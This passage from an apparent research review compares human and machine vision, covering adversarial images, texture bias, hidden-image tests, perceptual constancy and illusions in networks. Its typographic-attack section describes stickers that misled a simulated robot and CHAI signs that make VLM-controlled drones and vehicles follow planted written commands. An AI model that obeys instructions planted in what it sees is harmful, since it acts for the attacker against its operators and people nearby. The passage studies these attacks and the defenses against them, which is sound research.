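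They also distinguish adversarial examples from three kinds of image that do mislead people:

- Hard images are ones on which errors are simply likely, with no attacker involved.
- Ambiguous images, such as the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit, support more than one reading from the start.
- Visual illusions depend on particular arrangements, such as the surrounding circles in the Ebbinghaus figure, whereas an attacker can begin with almost any photograph and choose almost any wrong label.

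None of the human experiments meets all the conditions of their test.

| | Largest change to a colour value (0 to 1) | Viewing time | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed test | 0.01 | At least 100–200 ms | True class or an unrelated one |
| Elsayed and colleagues | 0.13 to 0.16 | 63–71 ms | True class or a similar one, or two wrong classes |
| Veerabadran and colleagues, paired pictures | 0.008 to 0.06 | Unlimited | Which copy looks more like a given class |
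| Gaziv and colleagues | No separate cap; typically about 0.08 at full strength | 200 ms | Nine classes, including the true one |

The criticism about hard images applies well to the study by Elsayed and colleagues. Their participants were right only about 75% of the time before any attack, so a small change to the images could have altered many answers. The smallest changes in the paired-picture experiment fall within the limit of 0.01, but they produced only a 52% preference for one copy over the other and did not make people see a crocodile.

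Gaziv and colleagues present a stronger challenge to the claim that only machines can be misled from almost any starting point. Their method also worked on arbitrary photographs from the internet, where people chose the intended animal 55% of the time. But the changes they made were not small. Their Euclidean length was roughly eight times that of a change of 0.01 to every colour value, which is about 3.9. The conjecture is still tenable, but only as a claim about how large a change people need, which is a matter of degree.

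*Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) describes images made at the boundaries between a network's categories. People disagree about what they see in these images, for instance a frog or a turtle. A search through a network can therefore produce ambiguous images, much as it can produce adversarial examples.

Elsayed and colleagues called their effect a new class of illusion, and the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) argues that the parallel between adversarial examples and illusions is more than superficial, partly because both can reveal how a visual system works. *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* (2026) supports a shared mechanism in one case. In a network built from the wiring of a fly's visual system, an adversarial texture on an approaching object disrupted the same motion signals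 as reverse-phi, an illusion in which a moving pattern seems to go backwards because its light and dark areas swap at each step.

A shared mechanism doesn't make illusions and adversarial images the same thing. In the Ebbinghaus figure, the central circles still look unequal even when a ruler shows that they are equal. No comparable measurement can settle whether a heavily altered photograph shows a dog. We can only rely on the judgement of people who look at it carefully, and if that changes too, there is nothing left for the appearance to contradict. This seems a stronger reason to keep the distinction than the fact that illusions need special arrangements.

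### Noticing the noise

A person looking at a noisy photograph of a panda can apparently see a panda with noise over it, which a standard classifier has no way to report. Zhou and Firestone make a related distinction between looking *like* something and looking *to be* that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be one. The classifier outputs a single label in either case, so we can't tell from the label "gibbon" whether it corresponds to looking like a gibbon or looking to be one.

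In tests on photographs of faces, *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) reports that people's detection rates for the noise were 60.8% at eight colour steps and 88.3% at sixteen. At two steps, people may often see no noise to discount, in which case their resistance must have some other source.

People can also detect an alteration without seeing it as separate from the object. Veerabadran and colleagues came closest to connecting the two. In a control experiment, people found pictures altered towards a class more distorted than those with a mirrored pattern, but perceived distortion did not explain which picture they thought looked more like that class. None of the four main studies asked the same person all three questions about the same picture: what object it showed, whether anything lay over the object, and what the added pattern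 resembled. It is plausible that people resist these attacks by separating the noise from the object when the noise is visible, but these experiments did not test this.

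## Objects whose texture, lettering or fine detail misleads

Most adversarial patterns are faint or meaningless to people, but models also make mistakes because of cues that everyone can see, such as an animal's skin or a word on a label. Researchers study these mistakes with the *cue-conflict method*. They build an input in which two cues that normally go together point to different answers, and record which cue the system follows. To find out whether a classifier relies on a cat's outline or its fur, for example, they can show it a picture with a cat's outline and an elephant's skin, because in an ordinary photograph of a cat both cues lead to "cat".

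### A cat with elephant skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made the best-known pictures of this kind for *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used *style transfer*, which keeps the contours of one picture and replaces its surface patterns with those of another. The contours came from 160 photographs of single objects on white backgrounds. The patterns came from 48 texture pictures, such as close-ups of fur or, for manufactured objects, many bottles side by side. Combining them gave 1,280 pictures in 16 categories. All four networks tested had classified every source picture correctly, so a failure to recognize the source pictures could not explain their errors on the combinations.

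Ten people saw the combined pictures for a fraction of a second each, followed by a burst of noise, and clicked on one of the 16 categories. As Wichmann and Geirhos explain, the time pressure was there so that the answers would reflect perception and not deliberation. The researchers then counted the answers that matched one cue or the other:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

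People's shape bias was 95.9%. The networks, which date from 2012 to 2015 and were trained on ImageNet photographs, scored between 17.2% and 42.9%. One of them, ResNet-50, labelled a cat with elephant skin "Indian elephant" with 63.9% confidence, and its next two predictions were a lemur and a black swan.

The formula leaves out answers that matched neither cue, and there were many of these because many of the pictures were hard for both people and networks. The size of the bias also depends on how the pictures are made. When Geirhos and colleagues cut the silhouette of one object out of the texture of another, instead of using style transfer, people still mostly followed shape, but the networks' texture bias was less pronounced.

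Networks follow texture mainly because it is such a good cue in ordinary photographs. A network that could only use patches nine pixels wide, far too small to contain an object's outline, still had the right label among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet pictures. Geirhos and colleagues restyled every ImageNet picture to look like a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. When trained and tested on pictures restyled this way, the small-patch network scored only 10.0%, while an unrestricted ResNet-50 scored 79.0%.

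Training on the repainted set raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%. The network's design had not changed, so its original texture bias must have come largely from the training pictures. *CNNs Don't See Shape* (Kayyam, 2026), a position paper, argues instead that texture bias is rooted in the architecture of convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image, and that more data won't remove it. That is hard to reconcile with a 59-point rise from new data alone, if shape bias is the right measure. But a shape bias of 81% only means that the network usually follows contours when they conflict with texture. It might be following the curve of an ear rather than the arrangement of the whole animal.

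### Does the network miss the shape or just not use it?

One could object that following texture isn't a mistake. A cat-shaped thing with elephant skin depicts no real animal, so "elephant" is not a wrong answer, and the instructions to the human participants stated that there was no right or wrong answer. A network may detect the cat's outline but classify the image by its skin, as someone sorting leather would. On this view, people and networks follow different rules when shape and texture conflict, and the experiment doesn't show what either can perceive.

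The objection is right about the basic experiment, which measures which cue determines the system's answer, not whether the system also registered the other cue. The simplest design that avoids this problem removes texture. When Geirhos and colleagues turned their objects into black silhouettes or line drawings, the networks recognized far fewer of them than people did. A preference for texture can't explain that result, because these pictures have no useful texture. The networks may have done worse because they had trained on photographs and had never seen pictures of this kind.

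Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University tested isolated visual cues on a much larger scale in a study published in *iScience* in September 2026. According to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), they altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories and showed them to people and to more than 200 networks with many different designs and training methods. Some pictures were plain silhouettes. Others showed texture without an outline, or filled the frame with many small copies of an object, which kept its inner details but destroyed its overall form. No network reproduced the human pattern of successes and failures across all conditions, and the networks consistently did worse than people when only the silhouette could identify the object.

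Having several conditions helps with the worry about unfamiliar pictures, because a network that did badly on anything unlike a photograph should also do badly on the texture patches and the tiled copies. The number and variety of networks also make it unlikely that the weakness is limited to a few old designs. But Südostschweiz gives only the ordering and not the size of the gap, so the best network could nearly match people or fall far short of them.

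In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, Baker, Cutler and colleagues (2026) gave computer models of objects the textures of other objects, so that shape and texture conflicted from many viewpoints. When there was no shading and only the outline conveyed shape, five leading networks named the shape in 35% of trials and the texture in 27%. People did a slightly different task, in which they were told which cue to use. They were right about shape 87% of the time and about texture 56% of the time.

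If the networks registered both cues and merely favoured one, nearly all their answers should match either the shape or the texture. Only 61% did, well below people's accuracy on shape alone. Baker and colleagues conclude that the difference in tasks can't account for people's advantage. This seems right, and it also means that the advantage can't be fully explained by people and networks favouring different cues. Unfamiliarity again leaves some doubt, since an object with the wrong texture may disrupt a network's response to both cues at once.

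The shape-bias formula gives a ratio, so it can't show how well a system handles either cue. In these results, the networks' answers were 56% shape and 44% texture by that formula. People's two scores give 61% and 39%, which is almost the same, although people were more than twice as good with either cue. People's scores come from separate instructions, so their 61% doesn't measure preference.

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) measures shape recognition without setting it against texture. Each test item is a pair of pictures with the same local textures, arranged differently to depict objects from two categories. A model gets credit only if it recognizes both, which requires some sensitivity to the arrangement because the textures don't distinguish them. On an earlier measure of the same kind, even models with near-human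 shape bias had only low to modest sensitivity to how an object's parts were arranged. This supports the suspicion that a network can rely on contours without detecting the overall form.

People apparently find shape hard to disregard, even when told to. In a control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues told ten people to ignore the shapes and click on the texture category, but the participants still showed a substantial shape bias. Researchers can also instruct VLMs to report the cue they would otherwise not use.

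AI vision systems name objects well enough that their weaknesses can go unnoticed. Inside Government's *Auckland researchers find blindspots in AI vision* (2026) describes tests in which ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were excellent at recognizing objects but bad at comparing the lengths of lines or unfamiliar shapes. A system that identifies a cat by its fur, its whiskers and the sofa it is sitting on has no such cues when it compares two unfamiliar shapes, which have no name or typical surface.

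### Two messages in the same letters

Some pictures show one thing in their fine detail and another in their broad pattern of light and dark. A viewer may see only a village street up close, then squint or step back and see that the rooftops and shadows form a word. HC-Bench, a test set from 2025, contains over 1,200 pictures with hidden words, objects and illusions. Eleven leading vision-language models scored close to zero on it, even with explicit prompts. When the researchers shrank the pictures to between 32 and 128 pixels, accuracy rose to over 99%.

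Shrinking a picture works because it removes fine detail and leaves the broad pattern. Reducing a picture from 512 pixels across to 64 replaces each block of 8 × 8 pixels with one pixel. If the new pixel is the average of the block, a line one pixel wide keeps only an eighth of its contrast, because it covers 8 of the block's 64 pixels, while a soft shadow 40 pixels across fills whole blocks and keeps nearly all of its contrast. The models could recognize the hidden content once the detail was gone, so not knowing the words or objects can't explain their failures at full size.

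İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026) tested the conflict more directly in *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, using pictures in which two texts occupy the same space. At each position, thin sharp lines outline one letter and soft shading forms another. In their example, the outlines spell "SORRY ROBOT" and the shading spells "HAPPY HUMAN". They made 300 such pictures and gave them to ten people and to six commercial models from mid-2026, two each from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families. The table gives the percentage of texts that the people and the models transcribed without error, with the models' results shown as a range across all six.

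| | Outlined text, 512 pixels | Shaded text, 512 pixels | Outlined text, 64 pixels | Shaded text, 64 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99.7% | 96.3% | 0% | 98.7% |
| Models, asked to transcribe all text | 80.3–98.7% | 0% | 0% | 93.7–100% |
| Models, told about both layers | 94.0–99.7% | 0–1.0% | 0% | 95.0–100% |

The last row matters most for the objection about policy. Its prompt explained that the picture contained two overlapping texts, one in sharp lines and one in shading, and told the model to read the outlines first, then ignore them and attend to the shading as if the picture were blurred. A model that had registered both texts and merely favoured the outlines would have had every reason to report both, yet none got more than 1% of the shaded texts right. The result at 64 pixels shows that the same models can read the shading in a smaller copy of the picture.

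The models failed in different ways. With the fuller prompt, the two Gemini models returned almost two texts per picture on average, but the second usually had nothing to do with the shading. The Claude models nearly always returned one text, which the prompt allowed if they could read only one. Anyone who counted the texts without checking them would have credited the Gemini models with an ability they lacked. In some cases a model got a few shaded letters right and filled in the rest, so some information from the shading evidently reached the output.

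There are two reasons for caution about the cause. First, İncidelen and colleagues did not test the layers separately, so these models might struggle with large soft letters at 512 pixels even without outlines on top. The HC-Bench researchers, however, tried blurring and further training, and their results favour interference from fine detail. Second, the human participants had no time limit and could squint or view the screen from any distance, while the models had to answer from one version of the picture. A model with a tool for resizing images could do the equivalent of squinting, but these tests don't measure whether it would do so.

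Deciding when to look again is the ability most relevant to appearance and reality. A person steps back from a picture because the first look may not have revealed everything. The models failed at full size when working from a single view, and a system might be poor at that but good at deciding when it needs another.

### Words on objects

Unlike a hidden picture, which has two correct descriptions, a mug with "bottle" written on it is only a mug. Misleading a vision model with written words is called a *typographic attack*. In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) trace the discovery to Goh and colleagues, who reported in 2021 that a handwritten label on an object could make CLIP classify the object as whatever the label named.

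CLIP is vulnerable because of how it classifies. Its two encoders turn the picture into a vector **u** and each candidate caption, such as "a photo of a mug", into a vector **v**. CLIP then chooses the caption with the highest similarity:

similarity = **u**·**v** / (‖**u**‖ ‖**v**‖)

A picture of the *written* word "bottle" can end up close to the caption for a real bottle. As a simplified case, suppose the picture's vector has a part of length *a* that comes from the mug and a part of length *b* that comes from the lettering. The two parts are at right angles, and each points the same way as its own caption. The similarities are then

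"mug": *a*/√(*a*² + *b*²)  "bottle": *b*/√(*a*² + *b*²)

and CLIP answers "bottle" whenever *b* is greater than *a*. The mug is still represented in the vector, but it has lost. Real encoders are messier, and researchers have traced much of the lettering's influence to particular attention heads, components that move information between parts of the image.

Newer models vary widely in how much misleading lettering affects them. The largest test on photographs of real handwritten labels is SCAM, a benchmark that Westerhoff and colleagues published in 2025. Iranmanesh and Liu report that accuracy on it fell by an average of 26 percentage points across 99 models. The drops for individual models ranged from 2.67 to 66.37 points. The range seems more informative than the average, because it means that a model can process both pictures and text and still lose very little accuracy. Lettering added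 by computer had much the same effect as handwriting, which makes the weakness easy to test for. İncidelen and colleagues recount earlier research showing that the size, colour and opacity of the lettering also affect how well an attack works.

The objection about policy is stronger here, because labels are often the best evidence available. People can't tell salt from sugar by sight across a kitchen, so they sensibly read the labels on the jars. CLIP's training may well reward the same habit. It used 400 million pictures from the web with their captions, and a picture with "bottle" written in it is presumably more likely than most to have a caption about bottles. Following the lettering is therefore often a good policy for matching captions to pictures.

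People who use CLIP as a classifier want to know what an object is, but one similarity score can't distinguish "this is a bottle" from "this has 'bottle' written on it". The errors are therefore partly due to using the score for that purpose. This explanation applies less to a VLM, because a researcher can ask it separately what the object is and what is written on it. If a VLM shown a mug labelled "bottle" answers "bottle" to both questions, it has failed to distinguish the object from the writing. If it answers "mug" and "bottle", it has registered both, and any mistake it makes in a less explicit task more plausibly comes from how it selects which one to report.

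### A robot that fetches the label

The distinction between policy and perception matters less once a machine acts on the answer. Iranmanesh and Liu placed stickers in simulated homes where a robot had to find a named object and carry it to a given place. The robot's standard object detector does not compare images with text as CLIP does, so lettering would not have misled it. They added CLIP to make the final decision about which detected object was the goal. They argue that many newer robots identify objects this way, and they first confirmed that lettering also misled an existing navigation system built on CLIP.

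The modified robot treats something as the goal if it scores high enough for similarity to the request. In trials without stickers, the true goal objects scored between 0.28 and 0.30 and everything else between 0.17 and 0.25, so the researchers set the threshold at 0.28. A sticker with the goal's name scored in the same range as the goal, so raising the threshold to exclude stickers would also exclude the real objects.

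Without any attack, the robot completed only 10 of 1,199 tasks and got as far as the final placement in another 49. Iranmanesh and Liu tested the attack only on these 59, because the robot might have failed the others anyway. In each task they put one sticker with the target object's name on a surface closer to the robot's starting point than the real object was. The robot picked up the wrong thing in 40 of the 59 tasks (67.8%). In 37 of those it took the sticker. In the other three, the sticker was partly hidden behind a knife, and the robot took the knife.

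The wording on the sticker probably caused this, rather than the mere presence of an extra object in the robot's path, since ordinary objects scored too low to count as the goal. But the 67.8% figure comes from a setup that favoured the attacker, with stickers placed where the robot would see them early and from the front. The simulator also does not model the physical difficulty of grasping, and a real gripper might fail to lift a flat piece of paper.

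The robot's first mistake persisted because it writes its labels into a three-dimensional map of the home. In several tasks it saw the sticker, went on exploring for some seconds, and then came back to pick the sticker up. The map recorded that the goal was at that spot but not that the evidence was a word, and the robot had no step for rechecking the label before acting. It therefore did not represent the difference between appearance and reality.

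Lettering can also affect a machine that identifies objects correctly. Iranmanesh and Liu describe attacks called CHAI, which use signs to mislead drones and ground vehicles controlled by large VLMs. The attackers optimized both the wording and the look of the signs, and the attacks succeeded more than 87% of the time in experiments with real robotic vehicles. A model that follows written instructions may read such a sign correctly, recognize it as a sign, and still treat the words as a command. Better perception would not prevent this, because the model's mistake is about whose instructions to follow.

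Two methods defend CLIP against ordinary typographic attacks. Defense-Prefix adds learned text before each class name so that the captions match objects better than they match lettering. The other method switches off the attention heads that carry the lettering's influence and needs no retraining. Iranmanesh and Liu note that both reduce the errors without eliminating them.

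## Why recovering real properties can produce illusions

Many visual illusions seem to arise from a normally sensible way of seeing. People usually need to know about objects, not about the light that reaches their eyes, and a process that serves them well for objects can make them wrong about the light.

York University's *How AI is helping York academics understand human vision* gives the example of a white shirt, which looks white in shadow and sunlight even though it sends much less light to the eye in shadow. This is one case of *perceptual constancy*, which means judging an object's size, shape or colour as stable while distance, angle or lighting changes.

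### Light, paint and shadow

The light that reaches the eye from a matt surface depends on the surface and on the lighting:

luminance = reflectance × illumination

Reflectance is the share of the light that the surface sends back, and illumination is the light that falls on it. A luminance of 30 could come from a dark surface with a reflectance of 0.3 under an illumination of 100, or from a lighter one with a reflectance of 0.6 under an illumination of 50. The reading of 30 can't settle which it is. An observer has to estimate the illumination from something else, such as the soft edge of a shadow, and then divide:

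estimated reflectance = luminance / estimated illumination

The philosopher Jonathan Cohen explains in *Perceptual Constancy* that in most computational research on colour constancy, researchers look for ways to estimate the lighting and subtract its effect. The nineteenth-century scientist Hermann von Helmholtz called this "discounting the illuminant".

The best-known illustration is the checker-shadow figure that the vision scientist Edward Adelson created in 1995, in which a green object casts a shadow across a checkerboard. Square A is a dark square in the light, and square B is a light square in the shadow. B looks much lighter, but the two squares are exactly the same colour in the picture, as Cutmore (2025) demonstrates in *The 10 best optical illusions that will blow your mind*. With the numbers above, both squares have a luminance of 30, but the viewer takes A to have a reflectance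 of 0.3 and B a reflectance of 0.6, which is correct for the depicted board though not for the image itself.

A program that reads pixel values would classify the squares as equal, so it would be unreliable for judging the paint on a real checkerboard. Correcting for the lighting can also cause mistakes about the scene. If someone painted a convincing shadow on a floor, a viewer would correct for a shadow that wasn't there and judge the painted area to be lighter than it is.

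An observer may not need to estimate the lighting at all, however. Neighbouring squares usually share the same light, so it cancels out when they are compared:

(reflectance₁ × illumination) / (reflectance₂ × illumination) = reflectance₁ / reflectance₂

Suppose all the light squares have a reflectance of 0.6 and all the dark ones 0.3. The squares next to A have a luminance of 60, and those next to B 15. A is therefore half as bright as its neighbours and B twice as bright as its own, which matches the ratios between their reflectances. A system that only compared neighbours would judge B to be lighter without detecting the shadow. Cohen notes that perceptual systems tend to respond to differences in magnitude, which he calls *contrast*, rather than to magnitudes themselves.

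Judging a surface's shade by comparing it with its surroundings fails when the surroundings differ in paint rather than lighting. If two identical grey patches lie under the same lamp, one on black card and one on white, the patch on black looks lighter, and here the viewer is wrong about the scene as well as the image. So a system that makes the same error as people on the checker-shadow figure may have estimated the lighting, or it may only have compared each square with its neighbours.

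### Angle and distance

Size poses the same problem. If an object covers a visual angle θ at distance *d*, its height is

height = 2*d* × tan(θ/2)

A ten-metre pole 100 metres away covers about 5.7° of the visual field, and so does a one-metre post ten metres away. To tell them apart, an observer has to estimate the distance, and someone who overestimates it by a fifth will overestimate the height by a fifth too.

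This suggests an explanation of the Ponzo illusion, in which two equal lines lie across converging lines that resemble railway tracks. If the visual system takes the convergence as a sign of depth, the upper line must be farther away, and a line that covers the same visual angle from farther away must be longer. The explanation works less well for the Ebbinghaus circles, also an illusion of size, because nothing in that figure suggests that one circle is farther away than the other. Cohen treats the Ebbinghaus illusion as a case of size contrast.

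### ConstancyBench

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested 155 VLMs on constancy of shape, colour and size. One question shows a bridge photographed at night and by day and asks whether the bridge's actual colour has changed. The correct answer is "no". Their test, ConstancyBench, consists mostly of photographs and videos, and some of the rest comes from classic psychology experiments.

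| | Questions | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation across models | Gain with ten times as many parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 30 | 72.3% | 17.0 points | 10.2 points |
| Colour | 50 | 58.8% | 18.5 points | 9.9 points |
| Size | 156 | 58.4% | 12.3 points | 13.0 points |

These questions total 236, the number of experiments reported in the paper's abstract and conclusion. The paper gives 253 elsewhere, but the models' overall scores match 236.

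Sun and colleagues conclude that shape constancy emerges before the other two, and they attribute this partly to simple geometric shortcuts that models can use. But the thirty shape questions may have been easier. Testing more models can't rule that out, because they all answer the same thirty questions.

The averages also hide large differences between questions. On one colour question 98% of the models were right, and on another only 13% were. Guessing would give 50% with two possible answers or 25% with four, so most of the models probably shared a mistake on the harder question. They may have gone by how the object looked, or they may have tended to give one particular answer.

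Larger models generally did better. Across the 151 models whose size was known or could be estimated, the best-fitting line was

accuracy = 0.477 + 0.120 × log₁₀(parameters in billions)

The line predicts 58% accuracy for a model with 7 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers, mostly weights) and 70% for one with 70 billion. But size explained only 28% of the variation in accuracy, and larger models may also differ in training data and methods. Sun and colleagues suggest that size constancy improves steeply beyond about 10 to 13 billion parameters, but a straight line can't show whether such a threshold exists.

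The newest models in the test date from early 2025, so the averages are a poor guide to what models could do by late 2026. The averages also include many small, weak models. The best model, OpenAI's o1, answered 91.1% of the questions correctly, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered 84.3%.

Sun and colleagues give no human baseline, but their questions come from a larger benchmark. *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (2024) reports that people scored 90.7% on that benchmark's constancy questions. It also reports 81.2% for GPT-4o, about three points lower than in ConstancyBench, so the two sets of results aren't strictly comparable. Still, the best model seems to have been close to human accuracy.

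### The same answer in a different light

Stable answers show *invariance*. If **x**₁ and **x**₂ are photographs of the same bridge in different light, an invariant system f gives

f(**x**₁) = f(**x**₂)

A system could achieve this by discarding everything that depends on the lighting. It would then be right about the paint but unable to detect that the bridge looks golden at night. It could also always answer "no", which is correct for the bridge and for two similar examples of buildings. Pairs of photographs in which someone had actually repainted the bridge would reveal whether a system does this.

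GPT-4o's answer about the bridge is somewhat better evidence. It answered "no" and added that artificial lighting gave the bridge a warm, glowing appearance, so it mentioned both how the bridge looked and how it really was. But the same explanation would suit almost any floodlit bridge, and it may come more from what the model had learned about night photographs than from comparing these two.

Sun and colleagues raise a related doubt about models' correct answers. Models might have *functional* constancy, which would persist under new physical changes, or only *correlational* constancy, which comes from seeing many similar pictures in training. Accuracy on familiar kinds of photographs doesn't show which one a model has.

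People perceive what has changed as well as what has stayed the same. Cohen describes a plain coffee cup partly in shadow. It looks the same colour all over, yet a viewer can see where the shadow falls, which would be impossible if the lit and shaded regions looked exactly alike. He therefore rejects the textbook definition of constancy as an unchanging response.

Cohen describes a 1986 experiment in which Arend and Reeves had people report each of these separately. Participants adjusted the colour of a patch under one light until it matched a patch under another. The same people made large changes when told to match hue and saturation, but very small ones when told to make the patch look as if it had been "cut from the same piece of paper". The patches didn't come from a famous illusion, so participants had no standard answer to recall.

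A VLM that is good at judging the colour of a painted surface should tend to misjudge the colour of the pixels that depict it, unless it can treat these as separate questions. In *Evaluating Model Perception of Color Illusions in Photorealistic Scenes*, Mao and colleagues (2025) tested judgements about pixels by generating 19,000 realistic pictures in which colours look different from what they are. Unlike flat figures, these pictures depict scenes that a model can interpret. Every VLM they studied showed biases similar to people's.

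The inference account predicts this, but comparing neighbouring areas could produce many of the same errors. VLMs may also have learned from text how such pictures look to people. Mao and colleagues then trained a model to predict both how people would see the colours and how the pixels really differed, so one system can learn to give both answers.

### Illusions from cleaning up photographs

Networks that have never processed language can't have learned about illusions from text. Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues trained very small networks to repair photographs (*Convolutional Neural Networks Deceived by Visual Illusions*, 2018). One removed noise, another removed blur, and a third removed the colour cast of the lighting. They then gave each network drawings of brightness and colour illusions and checked whether parts with identical values were still identical in the output.

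On five grey illusions, the networks for noise and blur each erred in the same direction as people on four, and the network for lighting did so on three. The lighting and blur networks also erred in the opposite direction on one illusion. The lighting network had learned something like discounting the illuminant, but its filters were only five pixels wide, much too small to cover a lamp or a large shadow. This supports the suspicion that a system can have brightness illusions without interpreting a scene.

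A simplified calculation shows how removing noise can create an illusion. Let *x* be the recorded value of a pixel and *m* the average of its surroundings. Suppose that clean pixels typically differ from their surroundings by *s*, that noise typically adds an error of size *n*, and that both follow a bell curve. The best estimate of the clean value is then

estimate = *m* + (*x* − *m*) × *s*² / (*s*² + *n*²)

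If *s* and *n* are equal, the estimate is halfway between the pixel's value and the average of its surroundings. Two pixels with the same value of 128 become 144 and 112 if their surroundings average 160 and 96. This procedure brings pixels in noisy photographs closer to their true values on average, but in a clean drawing it gives identical pixels different values.

In a follow-up, *Visual Illusions Also Deceive Convolutional Neural Networks*, Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues (2019) measured such an effect in a coloured version of White's illusion, in which identical bars lie on different stripes. The bars entered a small noise-removing network with the same green value, 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and came out at 0.64 and 0.36. Across all the illusions and repair tasks, the simpler networks shifted colours and brightness in the same direction as human perception about 80% of the time.

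By contrast, a modern noise remover with 17 layers gave the bars in the same drawing almost equal green values, 0.50 and 0.49. It reconstructed images well enough to leave a clean drawing almost unchanged. This counts against the suggestion by Gomez-Villa and colleagues that simple illusions of brightness and colour will arise in any system that performs basic visual tasks on natural scenes. The illusions may come from recovering the original image crudely, and a better method can largely avoid them.

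Gomez-Villa and colleagues also found that the 80% figure overstates the match with people. It depends on the assumption that a network's output is a picture of what the network "sees". To avoid this assumption, they adapted the colour-matching task that psychologists give to people. They searched for the colour that, on a neutral background, produced the same response in the network as a test colour on a coloured background.

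In people, a coloured background pushes the test colour away from its own hue. In the simpler networks, the background pulled the test colour towards its own hue, as the averaging calculation would predict. The networks with four hidden layers had illusions about as large as people's, but in the opposite direction.

### Still pictures that seem to move

In the rotating snakes illusion, coloured rings in a still picture seem to turn. Watanabe, Kitaoka and colleagues (2018) studied this illusion in *Illusory Motion Reproduced by Deep Neural Networks Trained for Prediction*, using PredNet, a network that predicts the next frame of a video. PredNet is based on *predictive coding*, the theory that the brain constantly predicts what it is about to see and learns from its errors. After training on videos filmed by a moving viewer, PredNet correctly predicted the motion of a propeller it had never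 seen. When the researchers gave it the still snakes picture, it also predicted rotation.

This seems to be another case of a useful process producing an error, since the training rewarded PredNet for anticipating real movement. Kobayashi, Kitaoka and colleagues (2022) extended the test to 1,500 images in *Motion illusion-like patterns extracted from photo and art images*, and found that the networks clearly separated a group of illusions from the other pictures. The original result is therefore less likely to have been an accident of one picture.

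But prediction may not be necessary. Bach and Atala-Gérard (2020), in *The Rotating Snakes Illusion Is a Straightforward Consequence of Nonlinearity*, produced the illusion with a model that predicts nothing. Its detectors compare brightness at nearby points, and their outputs level off when the signal is strong. If one detector signals 4 units of motion to the right and four others each signal 1 unit to the left, the total is zero. But if no detector can signal more than 2 units, the total becomes 2 units to the left, and the model registers motion that isn't there.

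The detector model also accounts for a weak reverse illusion that people see at certain shades of grey. Cheng, Rosario and colleagues (2026) note in *Neural networks reveal candidate computational mechanisms underlying anomalous motion illusions* that researchers haven't agreed on an explanation of the rotating snakes. Learning to predict video can be enough to produce the illusion, as PredNet shows, but people may see the snakes turn for another reason.

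### An illusion that networks did not show

Researchers at York University in Canada found a motion illusion that affected primates but not the networks they tested. Neuroscience News' *Optical Illusion Exposes Blind Spot in AI Vision* (2026) reported in October that the study had appeared in *Current Biology*. Yakubovskaya, Ramezanpour and colleagues (2026) give the details in a March preprint, *The macaque IT cortex but not current artificial vision networks encode object position*.

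The study used the *motion aftereffect*. After people watch a pattern drift to the right for a while, a still object seems slightly left of where it is. Twenty-two participants watched drifting stripes, saw a picture of an object for a tenth of a second, and clicked where its centre had been. Their clicks shifted left by 0.20° of visual angle after rightward motion and right by 0.13° after leftward motion.

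The researchers also recorded from the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of macaque monkeys, an area best known for recognizing objects. They fitted a *decoder*, which works like a probe, to estimate an object's position from the activity of many neurons when the monkeys had not just seen drifting stripes. They then applied the same decoder when the monkeys had. If the neurons' activity depended only on where the object's image fell on the eye, the decoder's estimates should have stayed the same.

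| | Difference in horizontal position after leftward and rightward motion |
|---|---|
| People's clicks | 0.33° |
| Decoded from macaque IT cortex | 0.84° |
| Five image networks with simulated fatigue | Less than 0.002° |
| SlowFast, a video network | 0.019° |
| ConvRNN, a network with feedback connections | −0.002° |

The decoded positions moved in the same direction as people's clicks, but the shift was statistically significant only after rightward motion. The decoded difference was also about two and a half times as large as the difference in people's clicks. The monkeys only had to keep their gaze steady, so the experiment didn't measure where they thought the object was.

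The result for ordinary image networks was certain in advance because they process each picture separately, so the same picture always produces the same answer. Yakubovskaya and colleagues therefore made the networks' units respond more and more weakly, as the monkeys' neurons did while the stripes drifted. The networks' position estimates became less reliable but did not shift. This suggests that weaker responses alone don't cause the illusion, and that it depends on which neurons weaken and by how much.

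SlowFast and ConvRNN are a better test because they process sequences of images, and so could in principle show an effect of earlier motion. A conference abstract, *Motion adaptation induced object position bias in macaque IT and SlowFast video recognition models* (Yakubovskaya, Ramezanpour and colleagues, 2024), reported that SlowFast showed a bias similar to the monkeys', but the later paper found almost none, so the result may depend on details of the test.

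The networks did not misjudge the object's position on the screen as people do, but they had no misleading appearance to overcome, because earlier motion hardly shifted their estimates in either direction. Yakubovskaya and colleagues suggest that illusions like this one are by-products of how the brain keeps perception stable in a changing world, and that future networks should have similar mechanisms. They did not test whether a network with the illusion would be better at anything else. None of their nine networks was trained to predict the next frame of a video, as PredNet was, so the experiments do not show whether that kind of training would produce the shift.

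## Seeing an illusion or remembering a famous figure

Unlike networks trained only to repair photographs, VLMs are trained on text that describes illusions. A VLM that calls the central Ebbinghaus circles equal may therefore be recalling the standard explanation instead of comparing their sizes. To tell which, researchers have to change the figure so that the remembered answer is wrong, and then check that the model could have detected the change.

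### What the early tests counted as correct

The first tests of VLMs on illusions differed in what they counted as the right answer. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023) tested whether models are fooled as people are in *Grounding Visual Illusions in Language*. Their reason was practical, since someone who asks a robot for "the darker square" on Adelson's checkerboard means the one that looks darker, and a robot that goes by pixel values will misunderstand.

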